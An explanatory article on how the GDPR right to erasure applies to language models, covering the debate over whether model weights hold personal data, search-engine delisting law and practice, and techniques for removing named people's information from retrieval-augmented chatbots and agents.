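# Keeping language models from returning information about named people after an erasure request

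## What an erasure request asks of a language model

An erasure request is a person's demand that an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. People in the European Union have this right, often called the right to be forgotten, under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data there since May 2018. According to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024), more than 120 other jurisdictions have data protection laws.

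An employee can carry out an erasure request for a customer file simply by finding the record and deleting it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains no such record. Its developers have trained it on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues, and the information it can output about a person is spread across billions of numbers. Regulators and scholars disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to those numbers.

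### The right and its limits

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is already public. The person sends the erasure request to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller has one month to respond, or three if the case is complex. It must erase the data if it no longer needs them for their original purpose, if the person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, if the processing was unlawful, if another law requires deletion, or if an online service collected them from a child. It must also erase the data if the person successfully objects to the processing, which is probably the most important ground for language models.

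Companies copy their training text from the web in bulk, without asking the people it mentions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, notes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that private companies often justify this by "legitimate interest", a GDPR clause that permits processing without consent as long as the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. Anyone whose data a company processes on this basis may object under Article 21 for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop processing the data and erase it, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the objection.

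Article 17 lets a controller keep data that it needs for a legal obligation, for legal claims, for public health, or for archives and research that erasure would seriously impair. The exception most relevant to published facts covers processing necessary for exercising freedom of expression and information. A newspaper can rely on it to keep a truthful report in its archive, but a search engine cannot always rely on it to keep linking to that report. Since the EU Court of Justice's Google Spain judgment of 2014, a page can therefore disappear from search results for a person's name while staying online. An AI company that invoked the exception would have to argue that the public needs a model that can state this fact about this person. The company could easily argue this for a minister's voting record but would struggle to do so for a private person's old debts.

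### Three places an answer can come from

Ilse Varnholt, an invented example, is a physiotherapist in a mid-sized town. Her first practice became insolvent in 2014. The local newspaper reported it, and a forum thread repeated the story. The newspaper later removed its report. A prospective patient now types her name into a chatbot and reads that she works at a clinic near the station, that she went bankrupt in 2014, and that a court once fined her for billing fraud.

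The clinic came from a document that the system fetched a second earlier. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns the question into a search and gives the pages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them. A search index has a separate entry, with an address, for each page or passage, so an operator can find the entries about Varnholt, delete them, and run the search again to confirm that they are gone. But deleting the entries does not fully solve the problem because, as Binns and Edwards point out, a model in a RAG system may still draw on its original training, and may also summarise the documents wrongly.

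The information about the bankruptcy came from that original training. During training, the program processes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. It then makes tiny changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the fragment that actually came next would have been slightly more likely. The newspaper report on Varnholt was processed this way perhaps a handful of times. Each pass changed a vast number of weights, and text about other physiotherapists, other insolvencies and other people called Ilse changed the same weights before and after. The model therefore has no separate entry for her that someone could delete. Nobody can confirm a removal by trying every possible query, as they could with an ordinary lookup table, because a model accepts any text, a small change of wording can alter the answer, and chatbots pick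 each next word partly at random.

Researchers have traced some associations, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, to particular computations inside a model, and have built tools to rewrite them. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) tests one such tool on GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion weights, by trying to change the surname of the US president from "Trump" to "Macron". The edited model answered "Macron" when asked in the original wording, and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change. But when the question about the president was reworded, the model answered "Trump" again. This is a single example on a small, old model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. If an edit to remove Varnholt's bankruptcy failed in the same way, users could still retrieve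 it by rewording their question.

The model generated the fine for fraud without a source. When the training text contains too little about a person to determine the next words, the model still produces a fluent continuation, and fraud is a plausible one for a sentence about a health professional with money troubles. A made-up detail like this is called a hallucinated personal detail. Deleting documents cannot remove it because no document contains it, and its status under the GDPR raises separate questions.

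The sure way to remove the newspaper report from the weights would be to retrain the model without it. Nolte and colleagues note that the energy for one training run can cost several million dollars, which rules out retraining in response to individual requests. Researchers are therefore interested in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Much of this work uses fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rewards each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

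Either way, the engineers need two sets of questions or texts. The forget set contains what the model should no longer be able to answer or reproduce, here questions about Varnholt in as many phrasings as possible. The retain set contains what it should still handle as well as before, here material about the town, the newspaper, insolvency law and other physiotherapists. In 2024 Binns and Edwards thought a model could be trained with human feedback to avoid information about particular people, but expected this to make it much less useful. They classed the method as a surface measure, along with filters, because they believed the information would remain in the model.

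### Whether the weights contain personal data

If the weights hold no personal data, all that effort is optional, and Varnholt's request covers only the fetched documents and the finished answers. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published by the Hamburg data protection authority in July 2024, argues that the weights hold none. A tokeniser cuts every sentence into fragments, or tokens, from a fixed stock of some tens of thousands, and the model receives only numbers standing for these fragments. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. On the authority's account, the name itself is not stored anywhere in the model. The weights capture relations between fragments, for instance that in certain contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than the "he" of "Mühe" ("effort")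 does. The authority concludes that training removes the reference to any particular person and leaves general patterns of language.

The legal half of the argument concerns the word "relating" in the definition of personal data. Hamburg reviewed the information that the EU Court of Justice had found to relate to someone, including internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each identifies a particular person or something that belongs to them. Neither the fragment "ller" nor a number recording what tends to follow it does this.

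Hamburg knew that researchers had made models reproduce training text, including information about real people, but it argued that this usually takes a targeted attack and that the attacker needs the training data to tell a reproduced fact from a coincidence. The Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, and Hamburg doubted that such attacks qualify. One research team had reported spending $200 on an extraction. Hamburg replied that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

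The Hamburg DPA concluded from this that people can direct an Article 17 request at the system's inputs and outputs, but not at the model itself. In its view, the developer must follow data protection law during training, but that law does not apply to storing the weights on a server. The Danish authority had reached a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from people's data but not the data itself.

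Binns, a computer scientist, and Edwards, a legal scholar, called Hamburg's claims misleading and in places incorrect. Tokens are often whole words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, have a single token for "Müller". A modern model also computes its representation of each token from the surrounding text, so its representation of "Müller" in a sentence about a goal depends on whether "Thomas" or "Gerd", the first names of two German footballers, appeared just before. Abstraction does not end data protection either, since saving a document as a PDF or compressing it also turns text into something no human can read, and data protection still applies. A pattern of language can also be information about someone. For example, "Obama" tends to follow "2008 US Presidential Election winner" because Obama won that election.

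Hamburg had anticipated their comparison with encryption. It wrote that a key restores the whole of an encrypted text, whereas no key restores the training data from a model. That is true, but it seems to miss the concern of someone like Varnholt. Her complaint is that a question with her name in it is enough to make the model produce one particular sentence. She isn't worried that a stranger will rebuild the training corpus.

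Binns and Edwards concede that a model trained on no text about a Mia Müller, but on texts about lying that mention several Mias and several Müllers, may output "Mia Müller has lied" without referring to anybody. They therefore allow that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, and about prompts too vague to single out one person. This concession is important because it means the same file of weights can hold personal data about one person and none about her neighbour, so there is no general answer to whether a model holds personal data.

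Nolte and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, argue most forcefully for the opposite view. They reply to the Danish authority that a statistical report, unlike a language model, does not return a sentence about a person when someone enters a name. They add that errors in the output do not help the developers' case, since a blurred photograph can still identify its subject. They also treat their edit of the president's name as evidence that the fact is stored in the weights. If they are right, uploading, downloading or fine-tuning such a model counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis, and Article 17 applies to what the weights contain. They accept that developers could hardly comply at present, but argue that the law still applies when compliance is difficult.

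The weak spot is the choice of a president as the example, which they made to avoid exposing a private person. They argue that this makes no legal difference, but it may affect whether the model has memorised the person's data. According to research they cite, models memorise what their training data repeat, and a president's name appears much more often than a physiotherapist's. Their experiment makes it hard to maintain that weights can never hold personal data, but one would have to ask the model about Varnholt to find out whether its weights hold hers.

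The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes a similar position. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no, and told the national authorities to decide case by case. It wrote that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in a form that differs from the original text. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not, are insignificant. The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

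The words "intentionally or not" undermine much of Hamburg's reasoning about the effort attacks require, because a patient who types in a name is not attacking the model. The Board also ruled that a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. A general chatbot that answers questions about public figures comes close to fitting that description. Nolte and colleagues read the Opinion as implying that most models are personal data. The Board did not write that, but it told authorities to expect, by default, that a claim of anonymity will need thorough examination.

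The Board was less definite about erasure. It said a company might accept erasure requests even where no ground in Article 17 applies, let people report how they got the model to reproduce their data so that engineers can try unlearning, filter outputs, and use later training to remove or suppress personal data. It presented all of these as extra safeguards that can help a company show that its legitimate interest prevails. It did not specify which change to the weights would satisfy a valid request, or whether a filter would be enough.

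### The law in December 2026

National authorities must take "utmost account" of such an opinion, but it does not settle the question for the courts. After the opinion, Germany's federal data protection commissioner held a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which accepted comments until the end of August 2025.

In July 2026 the Board adopted two sets of draft guidelines. The guidelines on web scraping include measures against memorisation, and measures that help people exercise their rights, among the safeguards that can support a claim of legitimate interest. The other set, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), builds on the Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB. The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the means of identification each is reasonably likely to use. This distinction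 could matter for model weights where only the developer has the training data needed to verify an extraction. It helps little where anybody can ask the model a plain question containing a full name. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gave 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation on the anonymisation draft.

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, in November 2025, and the member states announced their common position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count just because someone could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*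 that the member states rejected this and kept the existing definition. The narrower definition would have considerably strengthened Hamburg's position.

On training, though, the member states sided with the Commission. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would explicitly state that companies may process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, when they develop or operate an AI model. Many companies already claim this basis, so the change would mainly settle the dispute over whether they may. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), attacked the change as "digital expropriation". The member states have so far passed only a negotiating position, although noyb wrote that they had "passed" the change. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions can begin only then.

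The new article would make it harder for Varnholt to argue that the company trained its model unlawfully. Her right to object would then matter more than that argument, since the EDPB holds that this right applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interest.

Until the institutions agree, Article 17 and the definition of personal data remain unchanged. Varnholt can demand that the company erase her data from its stored training text, the documents its chatbot fetches and the answers the chatbot gives, and even Hamburg would support those demands. Whether she can also demand a change to the weights depends on what this model can output about her. The company must show that the likelihood of such output is insignificant, and a saved conversation in which the chatbot mentions 2014 without fetching a document would be strong evidence against the company.

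## How search engines remove results for a person's name

Search engines have handled requests like Varnholt's since 2014, nearly always by delisting pages rather than deleting them. A delisted page no longer appears in searches for the person's name, but it still appears in other searches.

The practice goes back to Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who objected that a Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper announcement about his debts. The newspaper had published the announcement lawfully and kept it online. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the case, Google Spain (C-131/12), in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2014). It held that a search engine operator is itself a controller because it decides why and how its search engine processes the personal data on other people's pages. The Court considered the effect on privacy serious because the results for a name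 form a profile that would be hard to piece together without the search engine. The operator must therefore remove links from those results when the person's objection is justified, even if the page is lawful and stays online. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, the person's rights generally override both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through the name. There are exceptions for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life.

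### From the form to the appeal

A request starts with a web form. According to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*, it should contain the web address of each page the person wants delisted, an explanation of how the page concerns them and why it should be delisted, the name for which Google should stop showing it, and an email address. People can add a nickname if they explain how it is connected to them. If six sites repeat a story, the person has to find and list all six pages.

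Varnholt would list the forum thread about her insolvency. If the newspaper's dead link still appeared in the results, she could list that too, and Google would probably remove it at once because it treats pages that are no longer online as clear cases. She would have no address to enter for the fraud fine, because no page mentions it.

Identity checks have become lighter. Google's first form, in May 2014, asked for a government-issued ID on which people could obscure everything except their name, the International Business Times reported. Microsoft's form for Bing followed in July and asked for proof of residence, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Submit Your Right To Be Forgotten Requests With Bing Now* (2014). Google's current overview does not list an identity document among the things to include. Regulators now treat heavy identity checks as a fault. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri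 recount in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) that the Irish authority reprimanded Groupon and Twitter for demanding national photo ID from people who had opened their accounts without one.

At Google, software sorts incoming requests. It can settle straightforward ones and passes the rest to trained reviewers, some of them contractors, who refer hard cases to senior staff and lawyers. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* describe the checks. The request has to be complete, and the person needs a connection with a European country, such as residence or citizenship. The page has to contain the person's name and appear in searches for it. Reviewers weigh privacy against the public interest only after these checks. Sun and colleagues put the average time to a decision at about six days.

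Google emails the decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses. The person can then ask the national data protection authority to review the refusal, or go to court. Costeja's dispute went through the Spanish authority and a Spanish court before it reached the EU Court of Justice.

Google also notifies the site's owner where it can, but no longer reveals anything about who asked. In its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), the EDPB endorses an older statement that routine notices to webmasters have no basis in data protection law. Its checklist *Search engine delisting* (June 2026) says that operators generally need not contact the site. The Swedish authority fined Google €7 million for notifying site owners, according to Sun and colleagues. Notification has some value, however, because Google and Microsoft both let publishers request a review of a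 removal, which publishers cannot do if they never hear of it.

### Privacy against the public interest

Before 2018, a person who objected to a search result had to show compelling reasons. The EDPB explains that the GDPR moved that burden to the search engine's operator, and that the person now only has to describe their own situation, such as a result hurting their job applications.

If the operator puts forward compelling grounds for keeping the result, the balancing begins, and the guidelines list what counts in the person's favour:

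- The person plays no role in public life.
- The information affects their privacy and has nothing to do with their professional life.
- A court has found the content to be hate speech, slander or a similar offence against them.
- The content looks like verified fact but is wrong.
- It concerns a relatively minor offence from long ago, and it harms them.

A person can also request delisting on the ground that the search engine no longer needs the data. This covers a company page that still lists a former employee, or a notice that stayed online beyond the fixed number of years the law required. Under the EDPB's checklist, an adult who regrets an embarrassing forum post from the age of 14 should normally get it delisted, but a high-ranking official who wants to hide an article on a recent corruption scandal in their own office may not.

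Most of the exceptions in Article 17 are of little use to a search engine. A law that requires a public register to publish a notice applies to the register and not to Google, although the EDPB accepts that such a law indicates some public interest. Google can't use the research exception just because its users do research, since it would have to be doing the research itself. Freedom of information is therefore the argument that matters in practice.

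Google's account of how its reviewers apply these criteria leans somewhat more towards keeping results. Google defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a page online, and takes into account journalists' judgement that a story matters, especially if it is recent. It also considers what people searching for the name might need to know, and says that future clients have a legitimate interest in reviews of someone who provides professional services.

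Varnholt could lose on that last point, because her insolvency concerned her professional life and she still treats patients. But the insolvency is twelve years old, she holds no public office, and patients can learn very little from it about the quality of her physiotherapy. Since Google would have to demonstrate the compelling ground, she ought to win. A reviewer who thought that patients should know about a practitioner's business record could still refuse her request without being obviously unreasonable, and she would then have to go to the regulator.

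In GC and Others (C-136/17), decided in September 2019, the CJEU considered search results containing specially protected data, such as religion, health and political opinions, or data about criminal proceedings. Kemp Little's *Forget me not* describes the complainants as public figures who objected to coverage of criminal and religious allegations about them. The law forbids most processing of such data, but a search engine could not operate if it had to obey this ban before indexing anything. The Court instead applied the ban from the moment someone asks for delisting. The operator must then check whether showing the link for a search on the name is "strictly necessary" for the public's freedom of information, a stricter test than the ordinary balancing.

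GC and Others also introduced a remedy short of removal. Suppose a page reports the start of a criminal investigation, and prosecutors later drop the case. Even if the public interest justifies keeping the page in the results, the operator must reorder them so that they give an accurate overall picture, with pages on the current legal position at the top.

In TU and RE (C-460/20), two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model and that they said were inaccurate. Google replied that it could not tell whether the articles were accurate. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), the operator must delist if the person proves that the information is "manifestly inaccurate". The person does not need a court ruling against the publisher. They only have to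 provide the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, as The Star's *Google must remove 'manifestly inaccurate' data, EU top court says* (2022) reported.

This helps people who have a document that plainly refutes the page, but does little for people who have only their word against a journalist's. The operator does not have to investigate, and may keep the link if the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious. The person then has to go to a regulator or a court. The CJEU's *C460/20- TU and RE v Google LLC* (2022) also dealt with the managers' photographs, which Google's image search displayed as thumbnails. An operator has to weigh a thumbnail's informative value without considering the article that surrounded the photograph on the original page.

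### Where the page disappears and where it stays

In an example Google gives, a man named John Smith asks it to delist an article about his trip to Paris. If Google grants the request, it stops showing the article for queries that contain [john smith] but still shows it for [trip to paris]. This rule follows from the 2014 judgment, which was concerned with the profile that a name search produces. People can still find the page if they remember the trip, the hotel or the name of the newspaper, or if they describe John Smith without naming him.

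A search engine answers queries using an index that it built beforehand. Vilella and Ruffo (2025), in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*, describe the most common form, the inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages that contain each word, along with the word's positions on each page. The engine fetches the lists for the words in the query, scores the pages for relevance and displays the best ones first. Many engines now also convert queries and pages into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, so a page can match a query even if they share no words.

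Deleting the article from the index would also stop people from finding it by searching for [trip to paris]. Deleting it only from the lists for "john" and "smith" wouldn't be enough, because the query [john smith trip to paris] would still find it through its other words, and a comparison of embeddings wouldn't use the lists.

Search engines remove results for a person's name with a filter that runs after ranking. The operator keeps a table in which each row holds a name, a web address and the countries where the removal applies. The engine ranks the results as usual, checks whether the query contains a name from the table and, if it does, drops the addresses listed for that name before displaying the page.

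This design is an inference, because Google and Microsoft have published little about how they delist results, as Sun and colleagues note. It fits what the companies say about the effects, and it fits the EDPB's statement that delisting does not erase the data from the source website or from the search engine's index and cache. A delisted link can still turn up for [trip to paris], so Sun and colleagues cannot be right, as a general description, that Google deletes the link from its databases. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because Vilella and Ruffo use "de-indexing" to mean removal from the index itself.

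This kind of filter matches text and can't distinguish between people with the same name. Someone searching for a different John Smith will also miss the article about Paris, but only that one address. A removal is easy to undo. If a regulator or publisher convinces Google that it was wrong, Google deletes a row from the table and the result comes back.

Search engines must erase data fully in exceptional cases. The EDPB gives the example of an operator that ignored robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Erasing a page fully takes much more work than hiding it. Sun and colleagues examined Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine, and found that its delete command only marks a document as deleted and removes it later. Copies can survive in caches, a log of recent changes, event logs and backups, and the backups keep them indefinitely.

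They then wrote about 450 lines of code to clean out all of these places and tested it on 36 million posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Clearing the caches cut the engine's speed to between 50% and 60% of normal for several seconds. The whole process took about 24 minutes, nearly all of it spent restoring the backup and making a new one without the deleted posts. This is tolerable for an operator that carries out deletions in batches.

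Delisting also has a geographical limit. The French authority wanted Google to delist results worldwide, but in Google v CNIL (C-507/17), the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) held that EU law does not require this. The operator must delist results on its search engine's versions for all member states, and must also prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the link through other versions. The Court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal under their own standards. Kemp Little notes that the Court also recognised that the balance between privacy and access to information can differ between member states.

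Google removes a delisted URL from results on all its European domains. It also uses signals such as IP addresses to hide the URL on every domain from users who appear to be in the requester's country. According to Google, a page delisted for someone in the United Kingdom remains visible to users elsewhere who search on a non-European domain.

### How many requests succeed

One request can list many web addresses, and the companies decide on each address separately, so the number of requests differs from the number of addresses. The totals below come from Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* and Microsoft's *“Right to be Forgotten” Requests*. Microsoft's figures include a small number of requests from Russia, which has a similar law.

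| | Requests | Addresses listed | Addresses delisted | Share of decided addresses delisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2014 to mid-February 2025 | 1,728,375 | 6,809,234 | 3,028,798 | 51.3% |
| Bing, May 2014 to June 2026 | 113,763 | 374,766 | 192,803 | 51% |
| Bing, January to June 2026 | 9,453 | 46,510 | 21,073 | 45% |

Google's share excludes about 900,000 addresses that it had not yet decided on or needed more information about. Neither company reports what share of requests it grants, and a company can grant a single request for only some of the addresses it lists.

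Journalists have often confused the number of requests with the number of links. In early 2018, Fortune (2018) correctly reported 655,000 requests covering almost 2.5 million links, of which Google had removed 43.4%. ITPro's *Google receives 2.4 million right to be forgotten requests* presented the number of links as the number of requests, which made the demand look nearly four times as large. Polskie Radio reported that Poles had submitted nearly 24,200 requests "to delete webpages and links" to Google in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, but it is unclear whether these figures count requests or links.

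The success rate is about half, but some refusals have nothing to do with the public interest. Google's common reasons for refusal include broken addresses, repeated requests for the same page, names that don't match, and pages that the person could take down without Google's help. The rate also varies widely between countries. In the first half of 2026 Microsoft accepted 56% of the addresses from the United Kingdom, 22% from Germany and 20% from Denmark. British requests accounted for almost half of all the addresses, and without them the overall rate would have been about 36%. The table doesn't include reasons, so the difference could come from the law, the reviewers or the kinds of pages that people complain about.

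Private individuals made 90.7% of the requests that Google has received since 2016. The ten sites from which Google has delisted the most URLs include Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and several directories of private people, but no newspapers. Google has delisted about three quarters of the URLs that people requested from the Swedish people-search site mrkoll.se (57,541 of 77,213), and about a third of those from YouTube. Much everyday delisting therefore hides home addresses and phone numbers, which raises few of the hard questions that reached the CJEU.

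### How delisting goes wrong

Sun and colleagues collected the 205 decisions from the GDPR's first five years in which European regulators found fault with how an organisation handled erasure. The decisions concern all kinds of organisations, including taxi firms and online shops, and only six concern Google. Technical failure to delete was a fairly rare complaint. In 79 cases the organisation had answered late or not at all, and in another 78 it had misjudged the exceptions in the GDPR or other laws. In 17 cases it had told the person it had erased the data when it had done nothing.

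Google's own faults were administrative. The Spanish authority fined it for making people complete a questionnaire before they could reach the request form. In another case the regulator agreed that Google was right to refuse a request, but fined it for not explaining the refusal properly. Google also received four fines for misapplying the exceptions.

Sun and colleagues found no case in which a regulator had punished an organisation for granting a request it should have refused. They conclude that it may be prudent to grant a request unless an exception glaringly applies. This approach protects companies but is bad for readers. A person whose request is refused can complain, but a reader rarely knows that an article is missing from the results. Regulators will therefore hear about too little delisting much more often than too much, and fines will push companies to delist more.

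If a search engine displayed a removal notice only on the pages where it had removed something, every searcher would learn that the person had wanted something hidden. Microsoft avoids this by linking to the notice at the bottom of all results pages in the countries concerned, whether or not anything has been removed.

News reports about a removal are harder to deal with. In 2015 the British data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, took up the case of a person who had committed a minor offence almost ten years earlier. Google had delisted the old reports. Several news sites then reported the delisting and repeated the details of the offence. The earlier removal did not cover the web addresses of these new stories, so a search for the person's name led to the offence again. Google refused to delist the new stories because it considered them part of a recent news story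 of public importance.

The Commissioner's Office agreed that the removal of search results was a legitimate subject for journalism, but it did not accept that people needed to find those articles by searching for this person's name. It ordered Google to delist nine of them within 35 days. The articles stayed online, and people could still find them by searching for the subject. The Spanish authority reached the opposite result that year, when Costeja asked Google to delist web pages that commented on his own case. By then his lawsuit had made him a figure of public interest, and his debts were part of the story.

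## Applying name-based removal to retrieved documents

A search engine checks a query for a name and removes delisted URLs from the results. Neither step fits a RAG system well, because the system often writes its own search query and gives the user a finished answer, with names in it, instead of links.

In another invented example, Corvin Haldersee is a tenancy lawyer in the port of Lünsand. In 2009 a court fined him for drink-driving, and the local newspaper covered the case in a round-up of four trials. A search engine has since delisted the round-up for searches on his name, because the offence was minor, old and unrelated to his work. The page is still online and in the search engine's index. A prospective client now asks a chatbot, "What should I know about Corvin Haldersee?" and then, "Has he ever been in trouble with the law?"

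### Where a system can drop the page

Many chatbots begin by rewriting the conversation as a search query. The client's second question contains no name, so the system might turn it into "Corvin Haldersee lawyer Lünsand conviction". A filter on the rewritten query will catch the name, which a filter on the latest message alone would miss. Rewriting can also drop a name the user typed, for instance by shortening a question to "Lünsand tenancy lawyer court record". The operator therefore needs to check the query, the message and the earlier conversation, though this still fails if the user has only described the person.

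The system then searches its index and collects perhaps fifty candidate pages. This is the best point to drop the round-up, since no later step will receive it. But the operator can only drop addresses listed in the table of removals. An embedding search matches meanings, so a query about Haldersee's convictions could also find an unlisted page about "the Harbour Street lawyer" whom police stopped at twice the alcohol limit. Google allows for something like this, since it may delist a page for a person's name even when the page's content doesn't include the name.

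A chatbot without its own index sends the query to an outside search engine, whose delistings may then apply. But delistings apply by country, and Google works out a searcher's country partly from the IP address. If a chatbot's server in Virginia sends a query for a user in Hamburg, an engine that relies on IP addresses could treat it as an American search and return a page delisted in Germany. The chatbot's operator would have to pass on the user's location to prevent this.

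Next comes reranking, in which a second model scores each candidate against the question and the system keeps the best ten. For the client's first question these might be:

1. his firm's website
2. the bar association's directory
3. the delisted round-up
4. an interview with him about rent law
5. a court decision in a case he argued
6. another such decision
7. a blog post that repeats the drink-driving story
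8. a concert programme naming a tenor who is also called Corvin Haldersee
9. council minutes that mention "C. Haldersee"
10. a general guide to tenancy law that doesn't mention him

The filter removes the third page, but the blog post still tells the story because Haldersee never found it and never listed it. A search engine has the same gap, but there the client would have to scroll down to the seventh link and open it. The chatbot's model processes all ten pages and may put the fine in its first sentence. A low rank in search results hides a great deal in practice, but it gives no protection with the chatbot once a page is among the ten retrieved.

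If the operator removes the round-up before the cut to ten, the eleventh page moves up. Vilella and Ruffo warn of a similar effect, in which removal may associate a person's name more closely with some other matter that the person may not like any better. They describe this as a shift in the embedding space. But deleting a page doesn't move the embeddings of the other pages, so in an ordinary RAG system the change would come from the next page moving up.

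Reranking is also a poor place to apply the remedy from GC and Others, which requires the search engine to list pages on the current legal position first. The model receives all the selected pages together, so their order guarantees little. The operator would have to make sure that the page reporting an acquittal is among the ten selected pages and that the answer mentions the acquittal.

The system then cuts the pages into passages and adds them, together with the question, to the text that the model receives. At this stage the operator can mask the passages about one person and leave the rest. The round-up has three sentences on Haldersee. The first gives his name, the second begins "The 41-year-old lawyer" and the third begins "He", so a program that removes only the name leaves most of the story in place. Page titles and web addresses need to be masked too, since a name can appear in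 the address of a page whose text doesn't contain it.

Finally, the model writes the answer and the system attaches citations. A filter on the finished text is a separate measure, but the citations need their own check. If an answer about Haldersee's tenancy work cited the round-up for his age, the citation would lead the client to the conviction.

Stored copies can make a removal ineffective at any of these steps. In *Submitting privacy-related requests to block results in the EU*, Microsoft asks Bing users not to keep their search results because it may later delist some of the pages. A chatbot operator that stores fetched passages or finished answers to save time has to apply each new removal to those copies too.

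### Deleting, masking and filtering

The three kinds of removal differ most in how they affect questions about other subjects. The table assumes that the operator treated the blog post the same way as the round-up, and that the model has no information about Haldersee from its training.

| Question | Filter the page only when the question names him | Mask his passages for every question | Delete the page |
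|---|---|---|---|
| What should I know about Corvin Haldersee? | No mention of the fine | No mention of the fine | No mention of the fine |
| Which lawyer was convicted of drink-driving in Lünsand in 2009? | "Corvin Haldersee" | No name | No name |
| What sentence did the landlord in the same round-up get? | Correct answer | Correct answer | Answer lost |

Deletion suits a company that runs a chatbot on its own files and no longer needs the ones about a former employee. On a public index, deletion would also take the other three trials away from everyone. Google already chooses between full and name-based removal for pages that show someone's private contact details. Under its own policy, it usually stops showing such a page for any search, but it limits the removal to searches on the person's name if the page also has content of public value or other people's contact details. A RAG operator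 could adopt that rule unchanged.

Masking preserves the most text, but a program has to decide which sentences are about Haldersee, and it will sometimes get this wrong. The program also has to remove whole sentences, because a model trained on the article may be able to supply the name if it receives "[name removed], a lawyer in Lünsand, was fined for drink-driving".

The operator only has to handle the pages in the table of delistings, not the whole web. The system can drop a listed page entirely when the question names the person, and mask the relevant passages in that page for all other questions. This requires little more than the filter and closes the gap in the table's second row.

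### Questions that leave out the name

Whether the operator has to close that gap is a legal question. The EDPB notes that delisting covers only searches on a person's name, so the system may lawfully fetch the round-up for "Which lawyer was convicted of drink-driving in Lünsand in 2009?" Someone using a search engine would open the page and read the name themselves, whereas the chatbot extracts the name and replies "Corvin Haldersee".

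There is a reasonable case for allowing this. In Google Spain, the CJEU was concerned with the profile that a name search produces, and the people who can do Haldersee most harm, such as clients and employers, start with his name. Someone who starts with the conviction already knows what happened, and may be a local historian or reporter with a good reason to ask.

But the chatbot's operator produces a new statement that links the name to the conviction, and Article 17 applies to a chatbot's output even on the Hamburg authority's narrow view. A rule that allows a page to stay in an index doesn't necessarily allow a company to write that statement. The name is also now in the conversation, so if the user next asks "What else do you know about him?", the chatbot will search for the name.

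The objection seems stronger, mostly because masking inconveniences the user so little here. The chatbot can reply that a local lawyer was fined and cite the newspaper. A user who wants the name can open the article, as they would have had to do with a search engine.

### Agents that search again

AI agents routinely make queries that omit the person's name, because they plan and carry out a series of searches to complete a task. Suppose the client asks an agent to check Haldersee's background. The agent searches for his name, and the filter drops the round-up. The remaining pages give his profession, his town and the years he has practised there. The agent might then search for "Lünsand lawyer disciplinary" and "Lünsand court lawyer convicted 2009". Neither query contains his name, so the filter lets the round-up through, and the agent matches it to Haldersee.

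A determined human could do the same, but few clients would bother. Delisting's protection depends heavily on people stopping after the first page of results, and an agent can run twenty more searches in the time a person takes to read that page.

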